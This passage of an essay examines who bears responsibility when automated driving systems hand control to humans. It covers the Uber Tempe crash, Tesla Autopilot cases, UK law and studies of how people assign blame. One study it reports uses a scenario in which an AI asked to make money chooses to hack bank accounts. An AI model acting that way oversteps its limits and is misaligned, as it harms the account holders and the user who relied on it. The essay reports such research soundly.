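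The usual reply is that drivers who accept control also accept a duty. They choose to switch on the driver-assistance system, and the car tells them to stay ready to take over. Their duty therefore begins long before the handoff, because they have agreed to keep watching while the system steers.

This reply is convincing only if the person could have fulfilled the duty. Drivers need almost three seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, so a request that comes half a second before a crash is useless to a driver who relied on it. If an employer has one person watch six plug robots, that person has accepted a duty that perhaps nobody could fulfill.

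### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

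The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, only as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

Uber had also designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, because it was worried about false alarms. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision when the delay ended, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

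Vasquez was looking down toward her phone for much of the approach. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. Steering switches the automation off, so strictly speaking, a human was in control when the car hit Herzberg. The car traveled about 35 centimeters after she began to steer, and a rule that considered only who had control at impact would assign responsibility based on that distance.

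The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator, it concluded, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators poorly, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of this complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

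These findings support both views of responsibility, but they have no legal force. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

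Uber paid money, but only the operator faced a criminal charge. This partly fits Elish's description, since Vasquez had no say in the delayed braking or the missing alert. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But her job was to watch the road continuously, and the NTSB's finding suggests that someone doing so wouldn't have needed to respond instantly. The better objection to the outcome is that Uber should have expected and guarded against such a failure.

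### When the automation gives up just before impact

Automation can also disengage by itself shortly before a crash. In June 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. If crashes were classified by who was in control at impact, a typical crash in this group would count as happening under human control.

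Autopilot may abort because it has met something it can't handle, and a driver who brakes at the last moment also switches it off, so the finding doesn't show that Tesla designed it to shift the blame. NHTSA also noted that, in the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds. Those drivers would have had time to act if they had been watching, but the handoff came too late to help them.

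Under NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, the Standing General Order of 2021, companies must report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it had disengaged by then. Tesla has used a 5-second window in its own safety statistics.

Any fixed window will misclassify some crashes, just as a fixed reaction window misclassifies some cases in robot training. A short window can miss crashes that the automation helped cause, while a long one includes crashes in which the driver took over 25 seconds earlier, had plenty of time and then made an unrelated mistake. A longer window makes sense for collecting reports, because reporting a crash doesn't assign blame. A court would still have to ask what the automation contributed.

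NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Misuse that a company can foresee is a design problem as well as the driver's fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury had to weigh a driver's fault against Tesla's over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the dark with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

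The federal court set out the evidence before trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Much of it pointed to McGee:

- He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road.
- About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned him that cruise control wouldn't brake while he did this.
- He would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.
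- He acknowledged that reacting to stop signs was his job and not the car's.

Other evidence implicated Tesla. The company told drivers in its manual to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, yet it didn't brake or sound a warning. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before impact and gave only a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

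Tesla also had a record of the 23 "strikeouts" McGee had received for inattentive driving in three months. He often got around the penalty by pulling over, putting the car in park and then continuing with Autopilot back on. On the final trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

According to Stempel (2025), the judge ruled that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She therefore let the jury decide the claims of defective design and failure to warn.

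The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee alone caused it by speeding through a stop sign with his foot on the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom threats and cause other collisions. It also warns that large verdicts could discourage companies from introducing features that save lives.

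Tesla's reply is strongest against the third feature, which would have had to act in the last seconds, while McGee was pressing the accelerator. The other two would have acted earlier. A block on unsuitable roads would have made Autopilot unavailable to McGee before he dropped his phone. It is uncertain whether he would then have kept his eyes on the road. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have stayed off his phone without Autopilot.

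In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported. McGee was not a defendant and had settled with the plaintiffs earlier. Tesla therefore owed only its own share of the compensation, but the jury added punitive damages against Tesla alone:

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation | about $129 million |
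| Tesla's 33% of it | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla | about $243 million |

The percentages determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed. A jury sets them by judgment, not by formula, and can consider how badly each party behaved as well as how much difference its conduct made. The 33% therefore shouldn't be read as Tesla's causal contribution as defined by the counterfactual measures.

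The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would be roughly $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

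### How much the person in charge contributes

Elish's argument depends on how little control the nearest person really has. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, offer a way to measure it. They use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human's share of causal responsibility is

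H(Z | A) / H(Z)

Z is the final action or outcome, and A is everything the automation contributed. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, and H(Z | A) is the entropy that remains once we know A. The person's share is 0 if the automation's output is enough to predict what happens, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose a system recommends braking half the time and continuing the other half, and a person makes every final decision. If the person is equally likely to reject either recommendation, the shares are:

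| How often the person follows the system | Person's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |

The person formally in charge can therefore contribute very little. If the system is much more accurate than the person, following it 99% of the time might be the right policy, but the system then makes most of the decisions.

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, published in 2021 as *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. People classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

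The measure describes how much a person's choices affect the outcome, not how good the choices are. Someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets a share of 100%. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for one crash. A safety operator may contribute almost nothing on a thousand uneventful trips and still be the only person who could have prevented a death on the next trip.

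*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of felt responsibility in an experiment with 274 people. Participants watched a simulated delivery drone and chose how to respond to ten emergencies. An AI system blocked unsafe options, leaving some people with six actions to choose from and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than the other three groups, which didn't differ from one another. The single-action group had also made the most accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies.

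People offered a single action could still reject it, but rejecting every action couldn't solve the problem, and hardly anyone did so. Faas and colleagues warn that a company could use choices like this to keep a person nominally in charge and then make that person a scapegoat. Their participants were novices with nothing at stake, and people can feel less responsible without being less responsible. But the results suggest that even two real options may be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility.

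### Rules that settle the matter in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for a crash. It covers cars that the government has authorized as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring the road. A company, the authorized self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how each authorized car drives. Some cars need someone on board who can take over, and that person is called the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself.

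The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or order it to fix the problem. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to drive.

The Act handles a handoff through a transition demand, a signal for the user to take control by the end of a set period. To get authorization, a car must make the demand noticeable and give the user enough time to prepare and take over. It must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The immunity normally lasts until the user takes control or the period ends.

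Suppose the user has 10 seconds to take over after the car demands it. If the car hits a cyclist 6 seconds after the demand, while it is still driving itself, the user has not committed a driving offense. If the user takes over at 6 seconds and hits the cyclist at 9, the user is the driver. If the user ignores the demand, the user's immunity ends at 10 seconds, but the company still has to ensure that the car copes safely. A system therefore can't transfer responsibility to the user by switching off a second before impact.

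Compensation follows a separate rule, set by the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If the car caused the accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't first have to prove which party was at fault.

The 2024 Act combines the two views. Responsibility follows control, but only after a handoff that meets the law's standards, and the company is responsible for meeting them. The Act would not have helped in Tempe or Key Largo, because neither car would have qualified for authorization. Uber's car was a prototype that needed constant supervision, and McGee's Model S was a driver-assistance car. The human in such cars remains the driver throughout. The Act addresses part of this problem by making it an offense to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In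 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

A rule like this depends on a reliable record of each handoff. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can keep their lane automatically on highways, requires one. The car must log the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand"), or starts an emergency maneuver. It must also record what switched the system off, and the log must hold at least 2,500 entries. If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car starts a maneuver to minimize the risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began.

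Like the control log in HABC, such a log shows courts only who had control. For the Tempe crash, it would show a human takeover 0.02 seconds before impact, and someone would still have to decide what that meant. People outside the company also need access to the record. Electrek reports that the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In its August motion, Tesla had argued that the court had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

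### How people divide blame

Jurors bring their own intuitions about humans and machines, and studies of those intuitions have produced conflicting results. Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes of shared-control cars to almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. If the second driver wrongly took control and caused the crash, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both drivers failed to brake for a pedestrian, people blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or the second driver.

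Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference. In three studies with 628 people in total, a human and a machine each acted independently in situations involving driving, medicine or military decisions. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

The 2026 study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found that people sometimes blame the AI more. In its first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average of 78.4 points out of 100 for blame and the user 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI had decided for itself:

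| Who decided | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The human chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame shifted to the AI when it chose the illegal method, but didn't rise further when it also chose the goal. When the human and the AI swapped roles in a later experiment, people rated the human as more of a cause than the AI had been, even for the same action.

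Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied cases in which nobody knows who made the mistake. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a bank employee processed loans with a partner, either an AI or another human, and something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the partner was an AI. The smallest difference, 47.8 points against 40.8, came from the first study. The difference held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame.

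The findings conflict partly because participants in each study received different information. People can judge the act when a story makes clear who did wrong, as in Meier and colleagues' studies, but otherwise they seem to assume that the human was in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and that this explained the shift in responsibility. The same assumption could explain why Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the human when both drivers failed. Meier and colleagues' machines acted independently, so people may have held them to the same standard as humans.

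The studies also measured different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner, so their result doesn't mean that the employee always got more blame than the AI. Perceived autonomy can't explain all the results. If it did, blame for the hacking AI should have risen when it chose its own goal, and swapping the roles should have mattered less.

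Only Awad and colleagues' scenarios involved taking control from another driver, and none of the four studies tested a handoff with too little warning. In the Tsirtsis driving experiment, where control could change hands, people judged the human mainly by whether that person should have known better. A jury that hears about strikeouts, advertising and missing alerts has much more to consider than someone reading a short scenario.

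Blame also depends on who appears in the story. Awad's coauthor Iyad Rahwan, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that the public and perhaps the courts may let manufacturers off too lightly in crashes with shared control, so safety regulation may have to compensate. But when the hacking study added the AI's developer to the story, people saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI didn't change. The Miami jury, which was judging a company rather than a car, still assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the company, but it chose to punish the company.
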